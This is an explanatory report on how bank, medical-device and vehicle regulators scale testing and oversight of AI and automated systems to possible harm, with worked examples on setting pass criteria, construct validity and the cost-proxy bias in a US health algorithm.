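The guidance is also not enforceable. The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if a bank manages model risk so poorly that it breaks the law or engages in an "unsafe or unsound" practice, the general legal standard for bank conduct.

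Because the guidance defines model risk by its financial consequences, materiality can be a poor measure of harm to customers. Suppose the same bank also has a $20 million car-loan program. If the program's scoring model rejects creditworthy applicants, the bank loses a little interest income, but an applicant may be left without a way to get to work. Under the EU AI Act, assessing a person's creditworthiness is generally a high-risk use, regardless of the size of the loan portfolio. US law against lending discrimination also applies regardless of a model's materiality, but an error that affects all groups alike would not necessarily violate it.

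The agencies left generative AI (systems such as LLMs that produce text or other content) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) out of the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI remain covered, so SR 26-2 applies to a neural network that predicts defaults but not to an LLM that summarises mortgage applications. A bank's own risk management should determine the controls for generative and agentic AI. The agencies also promised to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI.

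Examiners still asked about the excluded systems. The Daily Record (2026) reported in June, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening. The agencies also asked about human oversight, vendors and "kill switches" for turning systems off.

### The OCC's framework for generative and agentic AI

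On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI, *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the US government's new official term for AI in general, including ordinary chatbots and fraud detectors. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC told examiners to adjust their work to the materiality of each use, and it doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against the framework.

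The OCC says that a bank may classify its uses of AI by their potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency" (roughly, how much power to act the bank gives the software). Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. SR 26-2 would probably cover neither, because the first only follows fixed rules and the second is generative. The example shows a weakness in defining a model by its mathematics, since a bank could lose a lot of money through software too simple to count as a model.

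The law firm summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists more factors that a bank could consider before deployment and after any material change. They include whether a decision is reversible, how it affects customers, how sensitive the data are, whether anyone can explain the output, and what the system has permission to do. Considering the effect on customers could make the small car-loan model important even though the model hardly affects the bank's finances. The framework also contains an optional, illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers.

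The OCC describes two forms of human oversight. With a "human in the loop", a person approves each output or action before it takes effect. With a "human on the loop", a person watches the system and has the authority and the practical ability to step in. The choice between them depends partly on the volume of work. Suppose a bank's AI agent pays 20,000 supplier invoices a day. If an employee needs one minute to check a payment, approving them all would take more than 40 people working eight-hour shifts. The bank might instead require approval only for payments above $50,000 and have someone monitor the rest. But if the smaller payments are final within seconds, that person can't realistically stop a bad one, so the bank would also need automatic limits.

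The range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may, too, depend on how material the use is. The OCC also suggests adapting ordinary model risk management to systems that change often, give different outputs for the same input or rely on a vendor's continuously updated model. An annual validation suits a default equation that stays the same all year. But if the invoice agent runs on an LLM that its vendor updates every few weeks, the bank would do better to keep a fixed set of test invoices and run them several times after each update.

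The OCC advises monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. If the agent gets 99.99% of its payments right, it still makes two mistakes a day. Most would be trivial, such as paying an invoice a day late, but one could send $5 million to a fraudster, and the average would hardly change. For more consequential or autonomous uses, a bank may also test in advance whether it can detect a failure, suspend the system and carry on without it.

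The OCC does not require any of this. Even in its central principle, it says only that a bank's controls "could increase" with the potential consequences of failure or misuse. Morrison Foerster nevertheless treats the framework as a guide to what examiners may consider, and a bank that expects examiners to raise these points has good reason to prepare answers.

### The state examiners' playbook

State regulators had acted first. On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors announced an AI framework for examiners, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The framework covers state-chartered banks and other state-licensed financial companies. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that it sets out questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and that states supervise about 79% of US banks. Most US banks are far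 below the $30 billion threshold, so the framework covers many banks to which SR 26-2 largely does not apply.

It also includes generative AI, as PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) notes. State regulators were making AI part of routine supervision by November, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026). Their expectations for how firms document their use of AI, manage its risks and protect consumers were also becoming more concrete. A state examiner might therefore ask a bank more specific questions about a chatbot than any federal guidance on models does.

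### Flexibility and the power to object

Banks and some of their supervisors think the older approach led to too much checking. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year, which suggests that some banks or examiners had been treating it as though it did. *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter oversight for low-risk uses of AI. This seems right for a model like the footfall forecast, where a full validation could easily cost more than the errors it prevented.

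Critics worry more about the important models. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that SR 11-7 fitted LLMs badly but objects that the agencies removed it without replacing it. The OCC's framework has since filled part of that gap by giving examiners questions to ask, but it gives them no new power to act on the answers. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, because those policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general have also asked Congress to act, and contrasts their position with the federal agencies' decision to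 leave agentic AI out of their guidance.

The disclaimer in SR 26-2 changes less than it seems to, because a regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile already bars OCC examiners from criticising a bank for "non-compliance" with any guidance. Examiners may still cite guidance as an example of safe conduct. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools to ensure that banks' AI systems operate safely.

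Those tools may be hard to use before something goes wrong. In October 2025 the agencies proposed changes to how they treat unsafe or unsound practices. The Financial Services Forum's *Comment Letter on OCC Heightened Standards Proposal* (2026) quotes their view that supervisors should focus on practices "likely to materially harm an institution's financial condition". Suppose an examiner discovers that nobody has tested the mortgage default model against falling house prices. If the bank has $6 billion in capital, the possible shortfall of $50 million is less than 1% of it, and the bank could argue that this isn't material harm. The examiner might suspect that the shortfall would be much larger but could not easily prove it without that test.

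Letting banks classify their own models is most defensible where the bank itself loses money from a model's mistakes. A bank has a strong reason to get its mortgage reserves right, even though depositors and the public would share the losses if it collapsed. With the car-loan model, the bank saves money by testing less, while rejected applicants bear most of the harm from the model's errors. Examiners most need firm grounds to object in cases like this, but a measure of risk that counts only financial consequences gives them very few.

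## How medical-device and vehicle regulators scale evidence to possible harm

A medical-device company often can't sell a device until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, has reviewed evidence about it, whereas a US bank can start using a new model without asking its regulator first. How much evidence the FDA requires depends mainly on how badly the device could hurt someone.

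### Three classes and three routes to market

US law divides medical devices into three classes. Class I covers low-risk products such as tongue depressors, and most of their makers can sell them without a review. Class II covers moderate-risk products, including most AI that reads medical images. Class III covers devices that keep people alive, such as pacemakers, or that could cause serious harm.

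Most Class II devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), in which the maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate and be as safe and effective, and any new technology in it must not raise a different kind of safety question. For software that reads scans, the evidence is often a test on stored images that experts have labelled. A Class III device normally needs premarket approval, for which the maker must show, usually with clinical studies, that the device is safe and effective in its own right.

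Makers of low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA reviews the device on its own evidence and creates a new category for it. IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs without a doctor reading them, took this route in 2018. A competing product, EyeArt, used IDx-DR as its predicate in 2020.

More than 96% of AI devices go through 510(k), according to American Hospital Association figures reported by 24x7. Comparison with a predicate therefore matters more in practice than the other two routes, but it can let performance decline over successive products. Suppose an original product finds 95% of cases, and reviewers accept each new product as equivalent if it is no more than two percentage points worse than the one before. After three generations, a product that finds only 89% could be on sale. A fixed minimum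 for the whole category would prevent this.

A petition to the FDA would remove the comparison for certain radiology software, including programs that detect or help diagnose disease, according to the National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026).

### One update under a change control plan

Makers of AI devices often want to retrain a model after they start selling it. Ordinarily, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs a new submission to the FDA. A predetermined change control plan avoids this for changes the maker can foresee. In its original submission, the maker describes the changes, how it will test them and what could go wrong, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according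 to the law firm Covington's summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

In an invented example, a company sells software that moves X-rays showing a possible collapsed lung to the top of a radiologist's queue. The software's training data included few images from portable X-ray machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to leave their beds. The company's plan allows it to retrain the model on such images and reset the alert threshold. In a test on 600 images not used in training, each new version must flag at least 92% of the X-rays that show a collapsed lung and at most 10% of the others.

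A year after launch, the company retrains the model. The new version finds 194 of 200 collapsed lungs, or 97%, compared with 93% for the version on sale. But it flags 52 of the 400 other X-rays, leaving only 87% unflagged, which is too few to pass. The company may think, perhaps rightly, that finding more collapsed lungs justifies the false alarms, but under the plan it can't decide that alone.

The company raises the alert threshold and repeats the test on 600 new X-rays, because reusing the old ones would favour a threshold that happened to suit them. The software now finds 188 of the 200 collapsed lungs (94%) and leaves 368 of the other 400 X-rays unflagged (92%). The company records the results, updates the instructions and releases the new version without another submission to the FDA. It would need to make a new submission if the software were to dismiss X-rays without a radiologist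 seeing them, because that would change the intended use.

The plan works because the device maker decides what changes and when. A device built on another company's LLM is harder to plan for, since the vendor may update the model without asking the device maker. The FDA wants to know how makers should detect and evaluate such updates, according to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A contract that keeps the device on one version of the LLM would give the maker time to test the next version.

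In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI devices across their life cycle, including what makers should put in a submission. Two device-industry associations asked for changes, objecting that the draft takes one approach to all AI devices and neglects the simpler ones, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA listed finishing it among its top priorities for the next twelve months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI in that period.

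### Two axes for generative AI

The existing regulatory system is poorly suited to generative AI. A program that measures tumours on scans takes one kind of input and gives one kind of output, while a medical chatbot may receive any question and answer it differently each time.

In September 2026 the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but no generative ones. However, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, identifies UpDoc as a product with an LLM function that the FDA cleared in December 2025. Officials may not count UpDoc as generative because, according to Innolitics, its LLM handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines what happens.

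In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to the paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, it is not guidance and doesn't address whether the FDA has the legal power to carry out the paper's ideas.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) rates a device's risk by how independently the device acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The four levels of independence are giving information without direction, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting autonomously.

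Three examples from the paper, as Innolitics reports them, fall in different places:

- Software that gives a patient's risk of heart disease doesn't tell anyone what to do, so it is at the low end for independence. A wrong score could mean years of missed treatment, but doctors would have time to notice, so its consequences are probably moderate.
- A chatbot that tells a patient with chest pain whether to go to hospital is one step higher for independence. Its consequences are severe, because a patient who wrongly stays at home could die.
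- Software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat, with no clinician involved, is at the top for independence. Its consequences are usually limited, apart from cases such as a missed allergy.

The chatbot is clearly riskier than the heart-disease score because it is higher on both axes. The grid doesn't show whether the chatbot or the antibiotic software needs more evidence. Covington notes that the FDA hasn't explained how much scrutiny it would apply to each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to Classes I to III.

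A device's position depends on what it does in practice, so adding "talk to your doctor" to the chatbot's answers would not make them less directive. Reviewers would consider whole conversations, since a chat may begin with general facts and end with instructions. They would also count sending people to hospital unnecessarily as a harm, so a developer could not make the chatbot look safe by having it send everyone there.

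### Testing competence before sale

No one can test an AI system on every question a patient might type, so the FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach, modelled on how doctors take exams on a sample of cases and then practise under supervision. RAPS reports that two researchers, Patel and Blumenthal, had already proposed overseeing generative AI in a similar way.

The maker would first run benchmark tests on the finished device, not on the LLM alone. Innolitics lists ten areas to test, to be chosen according to the device's use and risk. For the chest-pain chatbot, the maker might test whether it recognises emergencies, admits uncertainty, resists attempts to push it off its task, and answers consistently when a patient rephrases a question or writes in dialect.

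Then comes "clinical confirmation", for which the paper describes five methods, in rising order of rigour:

1. running the device on stored inputs from real patients;
2. "shadow deployment", in which it runs alongside real care but nobody acts on its output;
3. conversations with actors trained to play patients;
4. clinicians' judgements of its output in real cases;
5. a prospective clinical study.

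The FDA accepts that some devices may not need a prospective study. Stored records might be enough for the heart-disease score, because the maker can check who later fell ill. They would be much weaker evidence for the chatbot, since a stored record contains only the questions somebody asked at the time. Shadow deployment would show what the chatbot advises, but not whether patients would follow the advice.

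Lenz thinks the FDA has skipped the earlier question of how makers should set pass criteria for a device whose answers vary. The paper does suggest comparing open-ended answers with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician in practice. That choice could decide whether a device passes. If the panel handles 98% of test conversations safely and the median clinician 90%, a chatbot that handles 93% safely would pass only against the median clinician.

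### Trading tests for monitoring

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers could repeat the benchmark tests at intervals, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift. Innolitics, which sells services to small device makers, strongly favours this trade. It argues that a study before sale covers one version of a device in one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring finds failures that nobody predicted. Lenz doubts that the FDA will follow through, because the agency offered a similar trade for other devices and then was reluctant to use it.

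The FDA is running a pilot called TEMPO that lets companies collect data from real use without the usual authorisation before sale. One of the companies, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, according to MedTech Dive.

Monitoring by sample finds common faults more reliably than rare ones. Suppose the chest-pain chatbot has 50,000 conversations a month and wrongly reassures one patient in 2,000, while clinicians review 200 random conversations a month. They would find such an error about once every ten months, and in that time about 250 patients would have received false reassurance. That delay would be tolerable for software that suggests hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy, one of the paper's low-risk examples. For chest pain, sampling seems inadequate unless reviewers concentrate on the conversations most likely to be dangerous.

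### What industry, clinicians and patients want

The FDA received more than 500 comments, and their advice varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation, supports the two axes but wants clear criteria and worked examples. It argues that without them, companies could place similar devices differently. It also worries that abrupt steps in the requirements would encourage companies to design around a boundary instead of reducing risk. It prefers testing a device on specific tasks to certifying its "competency", a word that suggests a general ability.

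The Chamber also objects to treating devices as riskier just because patients use them. It contrasts software that gives patients something to discuss at their next appointment with software that tells them to change their medication now. The FDA worries that patients are less able than clinicians to spot a wrong answer. Both points are reasonable, and regulators would address both if they placed devices on the grid according to whether someone able to catch an error sees the output before anyone acts on it.

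Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because developers are best equipped to evaluate them. At an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, a speaker from the American Medical Association asked developers to disclose their data sources, training methods and known biases, according to the FDA's summary. Another speaker, Robert Steinbrook, wanted the FDA to presume that some generative devices belong in Class III.

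In an earlier consultation on how AI devices perform in real use, patients called for stronger reporting after sale, while device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules, MedTech Dive reports. The AHA took a middle position and suggested that the range of monitoring should depend on a device's classification. It also pointed out that the FDA's reporting tool has categories for malfunction, injury and death but none for drift.

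Developers should probably do most of the testing, since hospitals can't inspect or retrain an LLM. But developers can't do all of it, because faults can also arise in a hospital's own software, such as Stanford's ChatEHR. The American College of Radiology recommends local acceptance testing, in which each hospital checks a product on site before relying on it.

Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, is more concerned about products that the FDA doesn't review. It wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. FDA review depends on intended use, so a general chatbot can go unreviewed even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

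### Why vehicle regulators ask for a safety case

Car safety rules have traditionally relied on tests with pass marks. In a crash test, a car hits a barrier at a set speed and instruments in the dummies measure the forces. The result is informative because a seat belt works much the same on the road as in the laboratory. An automated driving system, which drives without a person at the controls, must handle far more situations than any list of tests can include. A developer could also tune the system to pass a known list of tests. Proving its safety by mileage alone would take an impractical amount of driving.

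Regulators have therefore turned to the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases predate automated driving; Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

Suppose a company wants to run driverless shuttles in a town centre. One claim in its safety case is that a shuttle will stop for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van ten metres ahead. A shuttle that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 8.3 metres at 30 km/h, but needs about 20 metres at 50 km/h. A 30 km/h limit beside parked vehicles therefore becomes one of the conditions of use.

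Different kinds of evidence support different parts of the claim. A track test with a dummy can confirm the braking distance repeatedly without endangering anyone. A road test shows whether the sensors recognise real pedestrians with umbrellas and pushchairs. An audit of the company's safety management checks whether, for example, an engineer who changes the braking software has to repeat the track test. Reports from service may reveal something the company overlooked, such as wet leaves that cut the shuttle's deceleration to 4 metres per second squared. The shuttle would then need about 11 metres to stop from 30 km/h, and the claim would fail in autumn. Combining these results into a single pass mark would hide which part of the argument had failed.

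UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, uses much of this approach for systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It combines track and road tests with an audit of how the maker manages safety. In January 2026 a UN working party agreed a draft regulation on automated driving systems in general, based on a safety case, an audit, tests and in-service reporting. It sent the draft to its parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which was due to vote on it in June.

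The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require similar evidence. They also originally limited approval to small series, which for passenger cars meant 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. Such a cap limits how many people an undiscovered fault can affect, and regulators can raise it as evidence from road use accumulates.

A serious weakness of safety cases is that the company writing one wants it to succeed. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people, even though the fleet had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Regulators who rely on safety cases therefore need assessors with the skill and authority to dispute them, much as bank regulators expect "effective challenge".

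### American vehicles and crash reports

In the United States, makers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government does not approve vehicles before sale. Most of these standards predate automated driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, can investigate vehicles on the road and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. In January 2025 it proposed a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would examine companies' safety cases and safety management.

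NHTSA also collects crash reports under an order first issued in 2021. As amended in June 2025, the order covers crashes while an automated system is in use or within 30 seconds afterwards. Companies have five days, up from one, to report a serious crash, such as one that kills someone or sets off an airbag. They must also send monthly reports on minor crashes with more than $1,000 of property damage if the system drives the vehicle itself, but not if it only assists a driver. The order therefore requires more reporting where no person is responsible for the driving.

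### Burden of proof, later changes and withdrawal

| | FDA, for Class II and III devices | UN system of vehicle approval | US federal vehicle rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove what? | The maker must show equivalence, or safety and effectiveness, before sale | The maker must satisfy a national approval authority before sale | The maker certifies its own vehicle; NHTSA must show a defect if it wants to force a recall |
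| What can change without a new review? | Minor changes, and changes within an authorised plan | Changes that don't affect the approval; the authority also audits how the maker manages software updates | Any software, as long as the vehicle still meets the federal standards |
| What triggers withdrawal? | A recall, usually begun by the maker; the FDA can order one if serious harm or death is reasonably probable | The authority can withdraw approval if vehicles no longer conform to it | A defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety; the maker must fix it, often with a software update |

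The differences are clearest when an update makes a system worse. The X-ray company can't release a version that fails the test in its plan, but an American driverless-car maker can send new driving software to its whole fleet overnight, and NHTSA may learn of a fault only through crash reports. State rules can fill part of this gap. California, for example, requires permits for driverless cars and suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023.

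Relying on incident reports is easier to justify for cars than for diagnostic software, because a crash is visible at once and the vehicle's data usually show whether the system was driving. When software misses a collapsed lung, the patient may just seem to have got worse, and nobody may connect this with the software. The FDA therefore has a stronger reason to require evidence in advance instead of relying on monitoring. But a faulty vehicle update can kill a pedestrian before anyone reports a problem, and for harm that severe, the UN's requirement of approval before sale is the safer rule.

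## Setting pass criteria from the intended outcome

The rules described so far often leave the pass mark to the company or bank that has to meet it. Whoever sets it has to work it out from the result the system is meant to achieve.

### From outcome to test

Suppose a hospital wants software that ranks patients arriving at its emergency department by urgency. The intended outcome is that fewer people come to harm while they wait. To test for that, the hospital has to turn it into something narrower:

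1. a claim about the system, for example that it puts patients in the right order of urgency;
2. a measure, such as the share of patients whom senior doctors, reviewing the cases, think it misplaced;
3. a threshold, which is the largest share that the hospital will accept;
4. a test, meaning a set of cases and a procedure for scoring them.

Each step can go wrong separately. If patients come to harm because the department has too few doctors, the claim can be true without the outcome improving. If the reviewing doctors know what happened to each patient, hindsight may distort the measure. A test on weekday mornings provides little evidence about performance on Saturday nights. Mistakes in the claim or the measure are the most dangerous, because testing the wrong thing more rigorously doesn't expose them.

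Social scientists have long had to work out how to measure concepts such as democracy or ideology. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) apply social scientists' approach to generative AI. They distinguish the broad idea that people have in mind, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that measure it, and the resulting measurements. Their main example is text that demeans social groups. Evaluators first choose the groups, then list patterns that count as demeaning, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. After these steps, they decide who will count the patterns (linguists, members of the groups or paid crowdworkers) and write instructions for them.

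Keeping the definition separate from the test's code lets people who can't read code argue about it. They might notice, for instance, that the list of patterns leaves out common slurs. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) proposes a standard format for such definitions and a worksheet for checking them, and uses AI to help draft them.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

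The best-known case of pass criteria that didn't match the intended outcome comes from American healthcare. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to decide whom to offer them to. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

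The programme was meant to help the patients who would benefit most. The developers assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs, and measured need by the cost of a patient's care in the following year. Cost is easy to find in insurance claims, and care for sicker people usually costs more.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They also had the patients' later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results, so they could check the scores against both cost and health.

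The software worked when judged on cost but did much worse when judged on health. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The software automatically put forward patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk, and at that score Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

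The two results fit together because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but poverty, transport, work and distrust of doctors can keep people from getting care. An accurate forecast of Black patients' costs therefore understated their needs. The software did not use race as an input, so removing race from the data would not have helped.

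The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each model predicted:

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs among the patients it ranked highest | Share of all active chronic conditions among them | Black patients among them |
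|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A developer comparing the three on overall accuracy might have thought them nearly interchangeable, yet the choice almost doubled the share of Black patients.

Doctors made the final decision for many patients but did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health in each band would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

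When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Predicting a mixture of health and cost cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that the measure caused the problem, though it doesn't show that any patient's health improved.

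Even the better measure, a count of chronic conditions, has weaknesses. It includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed, so it probably understates illness among people who see doctors less. It also measures need rather than benefit. A nurse's weekly call might do more for someone whose diabetes has just got out of control than for someone in the last stage of heart failure, but it would take a trial to find out.

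Later studies have examined the same case. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) found that when developers have only a stand-in such as cost to train on, leaving out some of the input data can make the tool more accurate and fairer. This can happen because extra data can help a model predict the part of cost that reflects access to care. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a measure of how much two groups' data differ, which could warn developers about a bad label. Among high-risk patients, the paper found a significant difference between Black and White patients for cost but not for chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, the differences were significant for every label, so a label that suits one use may not suit another.

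Measures other than cost can also be poor stand-ins for the intended outcome. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) lists several ways recorded outcomes differ from what decision-makers care about. For example, a bank sees repayments only from people to whom it lent. A hospital may record few complications among its riskiest patients because it treated them in time. According to *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, many models are still trained on easily labelled targets, such as an expert's outline of a tumour, that are only loosely tied to how patients fare.

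### Construct validity

Health need is a construct, an abstract quality that nobody can observe directly and that people infer from things they can observe. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure of a construct is meaningful and useful. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, split it into seven aspects, each of which can be turned into a question about the health algorithm:

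- Face validity: do the scores look plausible? They did, because sick people tend to cost more.
- Content validity: does cost cover everything relevant to need, and nothing else? It also reflects access to care.
- Convergent validity: do the scores agree with measures of need that researchers have already validated?
- Discriminant validity: do the scores pick up something other than need? Few of the patients selected were Black, although Black patients were sicker on average.
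- Predictive validity: do the scores predict related facts that the developers did not build in? Equal scores went with unequal health.
- Hypothesis validity: do the scores support what researchers already believe about need, for instance that poorer people have more of it?
- Consequential validity: what happens when people act on the scores? Sicker patients lose places to healthier ones.

Convergent validity can mislead if the other measures share the same fault. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. A hospital that used that evaluation to compare its product with rivals would have been reassured. Jacobs and Wallach make the same point about COMPAS, the tool for estimating reoffending, which counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that count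 arrests, and all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest.

A measure must also give similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

A measure's construct validity depends on how it is used. Predicted cost, for example, is a good measure for an insurer planning next year's budget. Wallach and colleagues therefore want evaluators to recheck a measure's validity whenever they use it in a new setting.

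### Deriving a threshold from consequences

Once the measure is sound, the threshold can come from the harm that errors do. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, break the expected loss into three parts:

*expected loss per case = failure rate × chance that a failure reaches someone × average severity*

In this example with invented figures, a classifier puts 2% of messages in the wrong category, whether it is sorting a company's incoming mail by department or emergency patients by urgency from a nurse's notes. When it sorts mail, staff catch 90% of the errors and each missed one costs €5 in delay, so the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.10 × €5, or €0.01 per letter. When it sorts patients, staff catch only half the errors and each missed one costs €20,000 on average, so the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.50 × €20,000, or €200 per patient.

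If the hospital can tolerate a loss of €2 per patient, the failure rate must be no higher than €2 ÷ (0.50 × €20,000) = 0.02%, or one error in 5,000 patients. That is a hundredth of the classifier's present rate, which is already low enough for the mail room to use it.

The hospital can also reach its target by having staff catch more of the errors. It could keep the 2% error rate if staff missed only one error in 200, or cut the rate to 0.2% if staff missed one in 20. At present, halving either the error rate or the share of errors that staff miss would save €100 per patient, so the hospital should start with whichever is cheaper. Srivastava and Sah prove the general rule, which is to divide the budget so that the last euro spent on each reduces the loss by the same amount.

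They also think that organisations spend too much on accuracy and too little on oversight, but their evidence is weak. In their credit example, a lender's expected loss falls from $1,275 to $225 per application when people review the larger loans, but only because they assume that reviewers catch 85% of failures. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment caught a far smaller share when the software misled them. They also apply the formula to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012, and infer that its software release had a 98% chance of failing, but a single loss isn't enough to estimate that probability.

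The three parts can also affect one another. If the triage software's error rate falls to 0.2%, nurses will see mistakes less often and may check less carefully. If the share of errors they miss rises from 50% to 80%, the loss would be €32 per patient instead of the expected €20. The hospital therefore needs to measure how often staff catch the new version's errors in working conditions.

Severity causes a different problem, because the cost of individual errors can vary widely around the average. Suppose 19 of every 20 uncaught triage errors do no harm and the other costs €400,000. The average is still €20,000. A new version with an error rate of 0.02% would seem to pass, but if all its errors are the dangerous €400,000 kind, the loss is €40 per patient, 20 times the limit. The hospital would do better to set a separate threshold for dangerous errors, in this case one in 100,000 patients.

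Reducing dangerous errors usually means more false alarms. If the software marks more patients as urgent, it will miss fewer emergencies, but marking half the queue as urgent does little to show staff whom to see first. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, a systematic review, recommends fixing the alert threshold and the intended response before deployment. It also recommends that researchers report how many patients a model flags, how many flags are wrong, how many cases the model misses and how much work the flags create.

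The formula doesn't show where the €2 limit comes from. The limit could be based on present practice. Suppose nurses working without the software make errors that cost €150 per patient, while a version of the software with a 1% error rate would cost €100. Rejecting that version because it fails the €2 test would leave patients worse off. A more sensible minimum here is to do better than present practice, with €2 as a target for later versions. If a new service replaces nothing, such as a chatbot that gives medical advice at night to people who would otherwise have waited until morning, the hospital has to decide how much harm to accept in return for the service's benefits.

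### What an average loss leaves out

The formula assumes that harm happens only when the system fails, but the health algorithm caused harm while doing what its developers had asked. It predicted cost well, so a count of its failures would have been low. In *R-BED* (2026), Srivastava, who co-authored the formula, adds that harm can also come from a system that behaves exactly as intended or from a person who misuses it.

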